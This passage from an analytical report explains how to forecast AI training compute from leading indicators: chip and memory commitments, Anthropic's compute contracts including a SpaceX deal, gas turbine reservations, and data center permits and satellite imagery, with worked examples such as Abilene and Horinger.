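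Three months earlier, Nvidia's memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than four times the 2025 HBM market, which suggests the orders cover several years at much higher prices. Nvidia's commitments to its customers are weaker evidence of demand. Critics of "circular financing" point out that Nvidia helps pay for data centers that buy its chips, so part of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money.

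Cloud companies' capital spending plans can confirm the direction of a chip estimate but can't replace one, because they usually cover a full year and include land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Amazon's also include warehouses. Epoch AI used Amazon's early guidance for 2026, $200 billion, as one of three checks on its estimate that the company would ship about 390,000 of its own Trainium2 chips in the first quarter.

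A lease on a building or machine enters the balance sheet only when the owner hands over the property, so companies use a note to the accounts to disclose signed leases that have not begun. Amazon had $165 billion of these leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). This note is more useful to a forecaster than the balance sheet because it covers sites that don't yet exist. Amazon's cloud business also reported a backlog of about $578 billion that customers had agreed to pay as of the end of September.

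Adding these figures together would count the same compute several times. For example, Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is also counted in Amazon's backlog, where it makes up about 19% of the total. Amazon will spend some of that money on chips, and the chip designers will already have ordered the memory for them.

**AI developers.** Anthropic's S-1 gave outsiders a detailed view of a leading developer's compute contracts, but its total depends on what one includes:

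- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave $542–567 billion on October 26. This includes $125–150 billion for extra capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave at least $475 billion for cloud services alone, and up to $750 billion with leased chips.
- Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 gave $895.4 billion for compute and infrastructure. Sean notes that this leaves out the extra capacity, which consists of Google's TPUs. Adding it would take the total past $1 trillion.
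- A further amendment on November 10 gave $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The schedule of Anthropic's commitments is more useful for forecasting than the total, because about half of the total falls between 2031 and 2045, too late to help forecast the next few generations of models. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's payments are nearly 80% above its third-quarter rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion for the quarter. After that, the signed payments average about $117 billion a year until 2030, if the $451.6 billion includes the first year. This growth is slow compared with frontier training costs, which have been rising 3.5-fold a year, probably because Anthropic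 has yet to sign most of its contracts for the later years. Signed contracts show only the minimum Anthropic will spend, so they are less informative about later years.

### Ranking commitments by firmness

A promise to spend is worth more to a forecaster when breaking it costs the buyer more.

| Firmness | What the buyer loses by leaving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid | Money it has already handed over | Micron's $18 billion in cash deposits |
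| Take-or-pay | The minimum payment, used or not | Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon |
| Cancellable with notice | Payments during the notice period | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX |
| Announced only | Little beyond some embarrassment | The SK Group–Nvidia partnership |

Micron's deposits are about 18% of the minimum value of its 14 contracts, so even a contract with prepayment is mostly take-or-pay. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it spends less. Its contract with Microsoft, for at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, is slightly looser because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That clause could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

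The partnership that Nvidia and SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, announced in July is at the bottom of the ranking. It is worth more than $500 billion and covers memory supply and data center construction, but it rests on letters of intent, as Chen (2026) reports in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*. Although the sum is larger than Nvidia's $390 billion of reported commitments, a forecaster should give it very little weight until there are contracts.

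A take-or-pay contract is also only as reliable as the buyer's ability to pay. Anthropic's customers can generally reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The next year's payments look safe, since Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Payments in 2030 depend on revenue it has not earned. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of outcomes, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

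### The SpaceX agreement

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the owner of the Colossus data centers, changed several times within months. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The June prospectus added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, and described the capacity as about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

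By October, Anthropic's filing gave a total of up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. The two agreements still have an exit clause, but they now have non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. With 90 days' notice, the earliest exits would be in early April and at the end of May.

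At most about $19 billion of the $120.5 billion, or roughly 15%, is therefore firm, because on those exit dates Anthropic must pay for no more than six months at the full rate from December. Yet this contract also supplies the most compute per year. At $3.1 billion a month it comes to $37 billion a year, while Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can spend more than those minimums, but an estimate of its compute in late 2027 still depends heavily on whether either side uses the exit clause.

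The June terms work out to about $3,850 per GPU per month. At that price, the contract's $3.1 billion a month would rent around 800,000 GPUs, or fewer if the added machines are newer and more expensive.

SpaceX's revenue can help check whether it delivered the capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. That share comes to about $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October rates, as one would expect if SpaceX was still adding capacity.

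None of SpaceX's filings since the June prospectus has named Anthropic. When SEC staff asked in May why SpaceX had not filed the agreements, the company replied that contracts with a 90-day exit could not make it "substantially dependent" on the customer, and that it could easily find other users for the machines. A forecaster who read only SpaceX's filings would have missed the longer terms and the larger sum. SpaceX's answer also suggests that a cancellation would hardly affect the world's stock of AI compute, because the machines would remain in Memphis and another developer, or SpaceX itself, would train on them.

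### Finished chips in storage

Chips may go unused even after a company has paid for the components and assembled them. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the US approved exports. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed most of them before the fourth quarter, in which case many had already been waiting for months.

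The 700,000 H200s are easy to miss in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's January 2026 inventory included $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished chips and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to produce, so the 700,000 chips make up only about $2.45 billion of that inventory. Their combined computing power is 700,000 H100e, nearly half the estimated size of Colossus 2, the largest known AI site.

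Anyone tracking wafers, packaging or memory in 2025 would have counted these H200s as new AI compute. The order data gave the correct number of chips, but buyers could get them only with a government license. A rise in finished goods inventory is ambiguous for the same reason, since Nvidia may be about to ship a new product in volume or may have chips it cannot sell. The H200s also used scarce memory. At 141 GB each, they contained enough HBM for about 340,000 B300s, which would have provided about 860,000 H100e.

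## Gas turbine reservations and power supply

AI chips are useless without electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of the world's AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's, and the largest single sites need hundreds of megawatts or more. Utilities can take years to connect a customer that size, so some developers generate power on site, usually from gas. Others buy from a utility, which may then order its own turbines. Either way, orders for large turbines go to the same few manufacturers, chiefly GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany) and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan). Storrow (2026), in *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker*, calls GE Vernova a key indicator of how energy companies plan to power new data centers.

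### From a reserved slot to a running plant

GE Vernova sells gas turbines in two stages. The customer first signs a slot reservation, paying a deposit for a place in the production schedule. At a conference in March, GE Vernova (2026) said the deposit is usually 20–25% of the turbine contract. At that point the buyer may have no fuel supply or construction contractor, and some data center customers have not picked a site. The company books a firm order only when these are settled. Chief executive Scott Strazik said that moving from reservation to firm order takes 6 to 18 months, and that the gap was growing as customers reserved slots as late as 2031.

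| Step | Timing | What the buyer has settled | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot reservation | Start | A place in the queue | Some or all of the deposit |
| Firm order | 6–18 months later | Site, fuel and contractor | Termination fees, which rise as work proceeds |
| Delivery | About three years out | The machine | Full price, less resale value |
| Operation | About five years out | A working plant | Full cost of the plant |

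GE Vernova's presentations don't give the refund terms, so the last column reflects usual practice for heavy equipment. The deposit for a turbine slot is a slightly larger share of the price than the deposits Micron's memory customers have paid. But those customers owe the rest under take-or-pay clauses, while the holder of a turbine slot has not yet placed an order.

The largest AI sites take only about two years to build, so a turbine reservation made now for use in 2031 could come about three years before construction starts, which is more warning than any chip order gives.

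### GE Vernova's order book in 2026

| Quarter | New contracts (GW) | Firm orders (GW) | Reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 12 | – | – | 62 |
| Q4 2025 | 24 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| Q1 2026 | 21 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Q2 2026 | 20 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| Q3 2026 | about 11 | – | – | 122 |

July headlines such as Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) and Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) used "backlog" for the whole 116 GW, but fewer than half of those gigawatts were firm orders. The $197 billion order backlog that GE Vernova reported on October 28 covers the whole company, including wind turbines and grid equipment, and $93 billion of it is for servicing, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

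ServerNews also reports that the company signed 52 GW of turbine contracts in the first nine months of 2026. It had signed 41 GW by the end of June, so it signed about 11 GW in the third quarter, roughly half the pace of the first two quarters. The total rose by only 6 GW, which implies about 5 GW of shipments. That is consistent with the company's plan to be building 20 GW a year by then, or 5 GW a quarter.

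This slowdown is hard to interpret. In July GE Vernova expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 30 GW of 2031 slots taken. Customers may be signing less because they want fewer turbines or because the remaining slots are five years away. Equipment orders now cost over 20% more than in late 2025, but this doesn't settle the question because firm orders include turbines reserved months earlier, so prices lag demand. Fourth-quarter signings will provide more evidence. To reach its forecast of at least 130 GW by the end of December, the company has to sign about 13 GW, assuming it ships another 5 GW.

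For now, customers are turning reservations into orders. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that they converted 10 GW in the second quarter, about 18% of the 56 GW outstanding at the start of the quarter. At that rate, all 56 GW would convert in about 17 months, near the top of Strazik's range. But buyers rarely give up a slot during a shortage, so the rate is a poor guide to what they would do if their plans for AI shrank.

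The other makers are harder to compare, partly because they report in different units. Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in the fiscal year to September 2025, almost double the previous year's total, but turbine counts convert poorly into gigawatts. GE Vernova's second-quarter orders included 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivatives (aircraft engines adapted to drive generators), yet the aeroderivatives probably made up only about a fifth of the power. Mitsubishi Heavy said in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity, and ServerNews reports that it is modernizing production to serve AI data centers. ServerNews also reports that Doosan Enerbility of South Korea overtook Siemens Energy in US turbine orders, so tracking only the three traditional leaders now misses part of the market.

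### From gigawatts to chips

A forecaster who wants to know how many chips a turbine could run needs three assumptions:

- H100e = turbine capacity × usable share ÷ cooling overhead ÷ power per H100e

The usable share is below 100% because a site that makes its own power needs spare turbines for repairs and breakdowns. Cooling overhead is the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the computers. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, including some networking. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that comes to 0.8 kilowatts per H100e.

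| | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share of turbine capacity | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Cooling overhead | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Power reaching computers, per GW of turbines | 500 MW | 667 MW | 864 MW |
| H100e per GW of turbines | 0.63 million | 0.83 million | 1.08 million |

The number of chips a power supply can support depends as much on the chip generation as on the engineering. An actual H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, so the central case would support only about 480,000 of them.

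Newer chips will do more with the same power by the time today's reservations turn into working plants. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while record computing capacity has doubled every seven. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt grows about 43% a year. If that continued, a gigawatt of turbines would support about 2.4 million H100e in three years and 5 million in five. Two years of data are weak support for a five-year projection, but applying today's ratio to turbines running in 2031 would probably give a compute estimate that is much too low.

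### How much of the backlog belongs to AI

Most turbine buyers are ordinary utilities and power producers. In March, Strazik gave separate data center shares for firm orders and reservations. These shares can be used to estimate how much of the order book at the end of 2025 was for data centers.

| End of 2025 | Total (GW) | Data center share | Data center capacity (GW) | H100e (central case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
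| Firm orders | 40 | 10–15% | 4–6 | 3–5 million |
| Reservations | 43 | About a third | About 14 | About 12 million |
| Both | 83 | 22–24% | 18–20 | 15–17 million |

Applying the conversion to all 83 GW would have given about 69 million H100e, more than four times too many. Counting only firm orders from data centers would have left about 5–7% of the headline figure.

The data center share has changed little since. GE Vernova put it at about 20% of contracted gigawatts in both April and July, and Strazik told a conference in May that it was 20–25%. ServerNews reports the 20% as a share of customers rather than gigawatts. In March, Strazik expected data centers to make up about a third of 2026 orders. If their share was exactly 20% at both 100 GW and 116 GW, they accounted for only a fifth of the growth in between, though both percentages are rounded.

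The 20% also leaves out some AI demand. GE Vernova's April wording covered capacity "explicitly supporting data centers", so a turbine that a utility buys because a data center is being built nearby probably counts as ordinary demand. Outsiders would need the utility's filings to identify such purchases.

Even an exact split of GE Vernova's orders between data centers and other customers would miss most of the power that AI uses. A fifth of its 20 GW a year would give data centers 4 GW, enough for about 3.3 million H100e. The upper limit for TSMC's packaging at the end of 2026 is 4.9 million H100e a month, and powering one month of chips at that rate would take more than a year of those turbine deliveries. The remaining chips would have to run on the grid, other makers' turbines or other kinds of generator.

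### The boom of 1998 to 2003

In the late 1990s, several US states opened electricity generation to competition, and independent producers such as Calpine, Mirant and NRG raced to build gas plants. They ordered turbines years ahead, often well before their projects were certain, because they could not build without them. In 2002 US developers added about 58 GW of generating capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired.

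The expected demand never came, and Americans used only about 2% more electricity in 2003 than in 2000, while generating capacity grew by about a sixth. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 frightened lenders, and wholesale power prices fell. Calpine cancelled dozens of turbines in 2002 and lost deposits on them. Mirant and NRG went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. That year, the country's most efficient type of gas plant ran at about 35% of capacity on average.

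The order books predicted turbine installations fairly well for a year or two, because manufacturers had already started on many of the machines and developers were already building the plants. They predicted electricity demand badly and gave no warning of the downturn, since they were still full when lenders pulled out. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by treating a turbine reservation for 2031 as evidence that someone will have both the chips and the money to use it.

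Today's turbine buyers differ from those of 2000. GE Vernova has about 100 customers in 26 countries, and hyperscalers have far more cash flow than the independent power producers of 2000 did. The company is also expanding inside its existing factories and covering the cost with customers' down payments, so it has less reason to chase weak orders to fill new plants. But it still takes reservations before the buyer has a site or fuel, and it plans to raise output from 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, years before anyone knows what AI will earn. Strazik compares the present to 1945 and describes the early stages of a "super cycle", but he has a commercial interest in that view, and Turbomachinery Magazine notes that the industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity.

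Gas turbine makers sell to many kinds of customers, which makes their order book more stable but less informative about AI. If a cloud company gave up its reserved slots, utilities would probably take many of them, and the total might hardly change. The data center share of orders is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the total.

Turbine reservations are also only weakly linked to any one AI developer. At an investor meeting in December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) described talks with hyperscalers about minimum volumes for 2031 to 2035. Strazik said the buyers could decide later where the turbines would go and who would build and run the plants. Such a contract would be good evidence that a cloud company expects to need a lot of power in the 2030s, but it would not show whether the power was for training or for serving users, or which AI developer would rent the machines.

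### Power that bypasses the large turbines

Developers who can't wait five years buy smaller machines. GE Vernova sells aeroderivatives that produce 30–60 MW each and older heavy-duty models that produce 60–100 MW. It is adding 2 GW of annual manufacturing capacity in France for the heavy-duty models. Ken Parks, its finance chief, said that aeroderivatives and smaller gas units were meeting data centers' need for temporary power. The company booked 61 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. That count is probably a better sign of near-term AI demand than the gigawatt total, which large turbines dominate.

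Many substitutes for gas turbines never appear in GE Vernova's order book. Reciprocating engines, which work like a car engine, come in units of around 10 MW. A TD Cowen analyst told the December meeting that one of the largest suppliers of small generators had just announced plans to more than double its capacity. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. Bloom Energy already sells them to data centers, while Strazik said at the same meeting that GE Vernova's version was 12 to 24 months from commercial sale and 24 to 36 months from large-scale production. Batteries only store electricity, but they can cover short peaks and brief outages. This lets a site run more chips on the same turbines, which raises the usable share in the conversion above.

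Small machines can also lead a forecaster to count the same site twice. Strazik says some customers run a data center on engines until their heavy-duty turbines arrive, then keep the engines as backup in place of diesel generators. A site with 500 MW of engines in 2027 and 500 MW of turbines in 2031 has bought a gigawatt of generators but may run only 500 MW of equipment. The turbines would then give the site cheaper power but no new chips.

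## Data center permits and satellite images

Engines, fuel cells and batteries don't appear in a turbine maker's order book, but regulators usually have to approve them, and satellites can photograph them along with the buildings they power. A forecaster can use permits and images to learn where a site is, how large it will be and how far construction has got.

### The records a large site leaves

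A US developer files paperwork with several offices as a project advances. The timings below are typical, but local rules vary.

| Record | Usual timing | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase, zoning case | Before construction | Location and acreage | 100 acres in Memphis for Colossus 2 |
| Utility or grid operator filing | Before or early in construction | Megawatts requested, often for all phases | 1,480 MW for Microsoft at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin |
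| Tax-abatement agreement | Before or early in construction | Planned buildings and investment | Crusoe's Goodnight site in Texas |
| Building permit | Start of each building | Start date and floor area | Meta's halls in New Albany, Ohio, April–August 2025 |
| Air permit | Before generators or turbines go in | Number and capacity of generators | 14 buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, May 2026 |
| Water or cooling permit | Before cooling starts | Water flow, which limits cooling | 144,480 gallons a minute at Google's Omaha site |
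| Interior fit-out filing | Months before opening | Expected completion date | Building 2 at Abilene, Texas, December 24, 2025 |

The Memphis and New Albany examples come from the *xAI* and *Meta* entries in Baxtel's data center directory. The rest come from Epoch AI.

Air permits are the most useful of these records for estimating a site's size. Data centers need them because backup diesel generators pollute, and the applications give the capacity of each generator, often with blueprints and the number of buildings. From the May 2026 application for New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates that the 14 new buildings will add about 890 MW of computing equipment by March 2028, 22 months after the application. Generator totals can understate a site's size because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for only part of their load.

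Permits can also miss equipment. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its first Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. To power Colossus 2, the company put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may come from turbines that arrived between counts.

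### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements, social media and other databases, then searches satellite images for the exact plot. To tell a data center from a warehouse, its researchers look for rows of cooling units and backup generators, and for a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show individual fans, but frequent enough to date land clearing and roofing. Commercial images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better show how many fans each cooling unit has.

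Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI's calculation runs as follows:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ heat allowance
- Total site power = IT power × peak PUE
- Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and networking overhead)

IT power is the power that reaches the computers. The heat allowance covers heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the same ratio as the cooling overhead in the turbine conversion. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

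To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans. At Google's Omaha site it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow in the permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but some of this agreement comes from tuning the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a single-site record that doubles every seven months, an error of that size equals about three and a half months of growth.

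Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is far too high for a building of that size. It now puts the first building at 369 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so at New Carlisle Epoch AI has to rely on filings, roofs, generators and Amazon's own statements about chips.

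Analysts usually guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs.

### A worked example in Texas

Abilene is the first site in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each of the site's eight buildings, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, the developer, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1.2 kW, and Epoch AI's overhead factor for servers and networking is 1.74, so 103 MW can run about 49,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, that is about 125,000 H100e per building, close to the 127,000 in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The eight buildings together have 824 MW of IT power and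 just over a million H100e.

Opening dates are harder to estimate than size. Workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and Building 1 was running by late September 2025, about 16 months later. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that only 200 MW was operational, or two buildings' worth. Epoch AI then moved its estimated opening date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. On September 10 Oracle said it had delivered six buildings and 618 MW, which is 103 MW per building.

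Epoch AI based its November 1 date for the last two buildings on a comparison of Building 8 with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had in September, when Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 would need seven more months. Its revised date for Building 3 implies eight months, which would put Building 8 in late November.

### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has left far less paperwork, so Epoch AI looks for signs that machines are running. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI dated the opening of Building 1 to June 2025 because it saw smears on the cooling towers and a finished exterior. It dated Building 4 to May 2026 after also seeing cars parked out front. For Building 2, it found a local government notice of a "completion acceptance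 filing" from September 2026 and added three months for installing servers to estimate the opening date.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. That was 7% of Colossus 2's compute in early November and about 5.5% by the end of the month, after Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100e. Horinger's power is a much higher 14% of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Abilene uses about 0.8 kW per H100e and Horinger about 2.1 kW. An analyst who measured Horinger's cooling correctly but assumed it held Nvidia chips would have estimated about 210,000 H100e.

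The projection for Horinger's next building, due in February 2028, is based on less evidence. Epoch AI multiplies the building's reported capacity of 100,000 Huawei accelerators by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Epoch AI also cut its estimates on the day it published its report on the site, lowering the current one from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and the projected one from 168,000 to 141,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

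China has at least one known AI site larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in the same region with 123,000 H100 equivalents and lists its user as "possibly" ByteDance.

### The single-site record

| Date | Largest known site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
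| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted to these records in June 2026. Extending that line to the end of November gives about 1.43 million H100e, within 3% of Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2. The June list showed Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, holding the record twice in 2026. Epoch AI has since lowered its figures for Prometheus enough that it never held the record, so the table omits it. The trend still holds because New Carlisle was nearly as large.

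Projects already under construction suggest slower growth. Microsoft's Wisconsin site has one of the largest projected capacities for mid-2028, at 4.5 million H100e. If no other site exceeds that, the record for a single site will have doubled about every eleven months from November 2026. The seven-month trend would put it at about 8 million. Growth may really be slowing, or the method may be missing sites that don't exist yet. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in under 16 months, so one of those sites could hold the record in mid-2028.

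When the dataset launched in November 2025, it covered 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 2026 it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The missing compute includes sites under 100 MW, which are easy to overlook and may add up to a lot. Omitting these sites affects estimates of total compute but matters very little for the record for the largest single site.

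### How accurate the opening dates proved

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. Epoch AI's later pages on these sites are the Abilene page, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus*. They give IT power, so the table below converts their figures to total power using the PUE assumptions above.

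| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Last buildings opened June 2026, at under 0.9 GW | 3 months, and fell short |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January–July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

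Every forecast was too early, even the one for New Carlisle, which looked only about two months ahead. With a seven-month doubling time, a forecaster who expected each site four months too soon would overestimate the record by about 50%. Part of the delay at Prometheus comes from a change of definition, since Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centers and a tent as part of the site in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The later dates are mostly Epoch AI's estimates, though SpaceX's stock market filing supports the one for Colossus 2.

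The Wisconsin site stayed closer to its forecast date at first. Epoch AI expected the first building in March 2026, and Microsoft announced its opening on April 16. But Microsoft has since redesigned the later phases, and in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI has moved its forecast for full operation from September 2027 to May 2028.

Company announcements can be less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements from its builder, Khazna. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an initial phase. Someone who had worked on Epoch AI's dataset wrote the report, so it is not a fully independent endorsement of satellite tracking,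 but anyone can check the images.

A fast start at one site doesn't guarantee a fast program either. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings 12 months after starting to build upwards, faster than any other project it had measured, but that the Stargate sites as a group are running behind competitors' sites.

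These delays are weak evidence of how often developers abandon projects. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction starts and only if completion looks likely, which excludes most abandoned projects.

### Requests for power that lead nowhere

Abandoned projects mostly show up in the queues of customers waiting for a grid connection. A developer may ask several utilities to power the same data center, then build wherever it gets an answer first. Each utility counts the full amount. Other developers ask before they have land, money or a tenant. In Texas, requests from large power users passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice the state grid's record demand. Epoch AI's 99 sites could draw about 20 GW in total.

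Even a real builder's power request can overstate how much load will run in a given year. The regional grid operator planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026. The building that opened there in April draws about 440 MW at most, including cooling, and the next one is due in 2027.

Utilities and states have begun charging for places in the grid connection queue. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (measuredai) reports that both companies' sites in central Ohio are subject to a tariff from the utility AEP Ohio, which makes large data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they use less. After the tariff took effect in 2025, AEP Ohio's list of data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, prove they control the site,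 and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Such rules make the remaining requests more informative, but forecasters have to allow for the drop when the rules take effect, because AI developers' plans had hardly changed when AEP Ohio's total fell.

Local opposition can change where a project puts its equipment without stopping the project. xAI put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, as officials and residents in Memphis turned against more gas generation in their city. Opposition can also threaten sites that have already opened. In May 2026 the NAACP asked a court to shut down the Southaven turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

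### Whose compute is it?

The name on a permit is often unfamiliar. xAI bought the land for Colossus 2 through an affiliate called CTC Properties. Baxtel's *OpenAI* reports that at Abilene, Lancium owns the campus, Crusoe built the buildings and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the machines for OpenAI. The same entry lists some expansion phases as cancelled. Epoch AI's data show Microsoft as the owner and user of a Crusoe expansion in Abilene due in late 2027, so Microsoft may have taken the space.

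Ownership can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that the SpaceX contract gave Anthropic the use of all 276,000 H100e at the first Memphis site, but images of the site would look the same before and after the deal.

A building's size also doesn't show what the chips inside it are used for. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

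A developer can also train one model across several sites. When Microsoft opened its Atlanta data center in November 2025, it said it would link the site with others around the country to pool their computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI 'super factory' online* (2025). Atlanta has 769,000 H100e, the fifth most of any known site. Adding the 446,000 at the Wisconsin site would give Microsoft about 1.2 million H100e for a single run, more than any one site has except Colossus 2.

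## From installed chips to the size of a training run

The FLOP total of a run on Microsoft's 1.2 million linked H100e would depend on how hard the chips worked and for how long. To get from chip orders to the size of a training run, a forecaster has to multiply seven numbers:

- Training compute (FLOP) = chips sold × fraction installed × developer's share × fraction of the developer's fleet in the run × peak speed × utilization × duration

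The number of chips is in H100 equivalents (H100e), peak speed is in FLOP per second for one H100, and duration is in seconds. Utilization is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their peak speed.

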